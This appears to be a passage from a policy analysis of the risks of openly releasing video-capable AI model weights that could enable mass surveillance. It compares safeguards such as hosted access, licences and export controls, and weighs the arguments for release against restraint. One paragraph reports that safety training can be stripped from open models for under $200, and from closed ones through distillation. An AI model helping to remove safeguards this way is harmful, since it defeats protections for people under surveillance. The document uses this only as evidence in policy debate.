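| Measure | Who acts | What it can stop | Cost to legitimate users | Evidence that it works | Effect on the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Developer | Use by customers it detects and refuses | Must share footage and depend on the provider | Providers have closed accounts, but users can switch to open models | Cannot use this model secretly, but can choose another |
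| Vetted access to weights | Developer or regulator | Downloads by unknown people | Small groups may fail the checks | Llama's weights leaked in about a week | Refused, until someone leaks a copy |
| No identity data in training | Developer | Ready-made matching of people | Sport, film and war crimes work lose a function | Good for biology text, doubtful for video | Must retrain or add another model |
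| Testing before release | Developer or public body | Nothing alone, but can lead to a delay or refusal | Time and money | NIST's tests show that measurement is possible | None, unless the result changes the release |
| Licence terms | Developer | Use by companies that fear lawsuits | Legal uncertainty | No known court case over surveillance | Very little |
| Licence for finished systems | Export authorities | Sales abroad | Paperwork for similar products | Mixed record with spyware | None, as it sells at home |
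| Limits on distribution sites and cloud services | Companies or government | Easy downloads and rented computing | Potentially high, if models disappear | Microsoft cut off one user, who moved the data | Little, as it can run the model itself |
| Limits on customisation and support | Developer or export authorities | Expert help | Very low | Useful against spyware, which needs constant updates | Slower and perhaps less accurate work |
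| Lists of named users | Governments | Purchases of foreign parts | Low | Hurt NSO, but much less the camera makers | Higher costs |
| Limits on police use | Legislators and courts | The abuse itself, with any model | Very low outside policing | New in the EU, with gaps and delays | None, unless its own country adopts them |
| Codes for buyers | Governments | Contracts with irresponsible suppliers | Very low | Voluntary and too recent to judge | None, unless its own country joins |

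Only a limit on police use would protect a protester from every model, and the government in the example is unlikely to adopt one. Foreign governments' measures against the integrator would mostly make its work slower or more expensive. Measures before release could prevent the integrator from getting this model, but whether that protects the protester depends on what other models the integrator could use instead.

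### The case for open release

Open weights let people check a system without asking its owner. Suppose a man believes that police cameras wrongly matched him to a suspect. If the police system uses a published model, his lawyer's expert can run the same weights on test footage and measure how often the model mistakes one person for another. With a hosted model, the expert would need the provider's permission, and the provider might have changed the model since the arrest. More broadly, Nobel and colleagues write that researchers everywhere can probe a public model for flaws and biases and share what they find.

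They also note that, without the training data, outsiders often cannot tell why a model makes a mistake and may need the original developer to correct it. This weakens the comparison with open-source software, but the man in the example still benefits, because his expert has to show only that the mistake happens.

Open release also helps people whom a hosted service would serve poorly. A developer of tools for blind people can keep a user's photographs of friends on the user's phone. A human rights group can search sensitive footage on an offline computer and use the model to find and blur faces before publishing a video. The MIT researcher who adapted Molmo 2 to track salmon needed weights he could retrain.

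The strongest practical argument for release is that substitutes are available. If Alibaba's models can already do nearly as much, withholding the example model would deprive the auditor and the blind user of a tool, while the integrator would download another one. This argument holds only if the model is not much better or easier to use than its rivals, which the developer can test.

### The case for restraint

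The strongest argument for restraint is that monitoring many people used to be expensive. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and pays people $10 an hour to watch ten screens each. Watching all of them around the clock takes 2,400 hours of work a day and costs $24,000. Long and colleagues' system answered questions about videos averaging 68 minutes for about 14 cents each. One question per camera per hour would cost:

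24,000 questions × $0.14 = $3,360 a day

The model would miss things, as would a person watching ten screens. But the police could use it to search last month's recordings, which no one had time to watch, and a force with its own processors would pay no fee per question. The number of officers has always limited how many people a government can follow, even where the law did not. Cheap video analysis weakens that limit for every government at once, including those without courts that could limit surveillance instead.

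This argument is stronger because safeguards can be removed. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined user can strip the safety training from an open model for less than $200. The Tech Policy Press article argues that this is no reason to leave safeguards out, since people can also remove them from closed models through distillation or further training. Even so, safeguards that can be removed for less than $200 would do little to stop a police supplier.

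Release is also permanent, so a developer that publishes a model and then finds that the risk was large can do almost nothing. If it waits six months and finds that the risk was small, it has delayed researchers by six months. When the evidence is uncertain, this difference favours waiting, even if the two outcomes seem equally likely. The case for waiting is weaker when a similar model is already public, because a delay then achieves very little.
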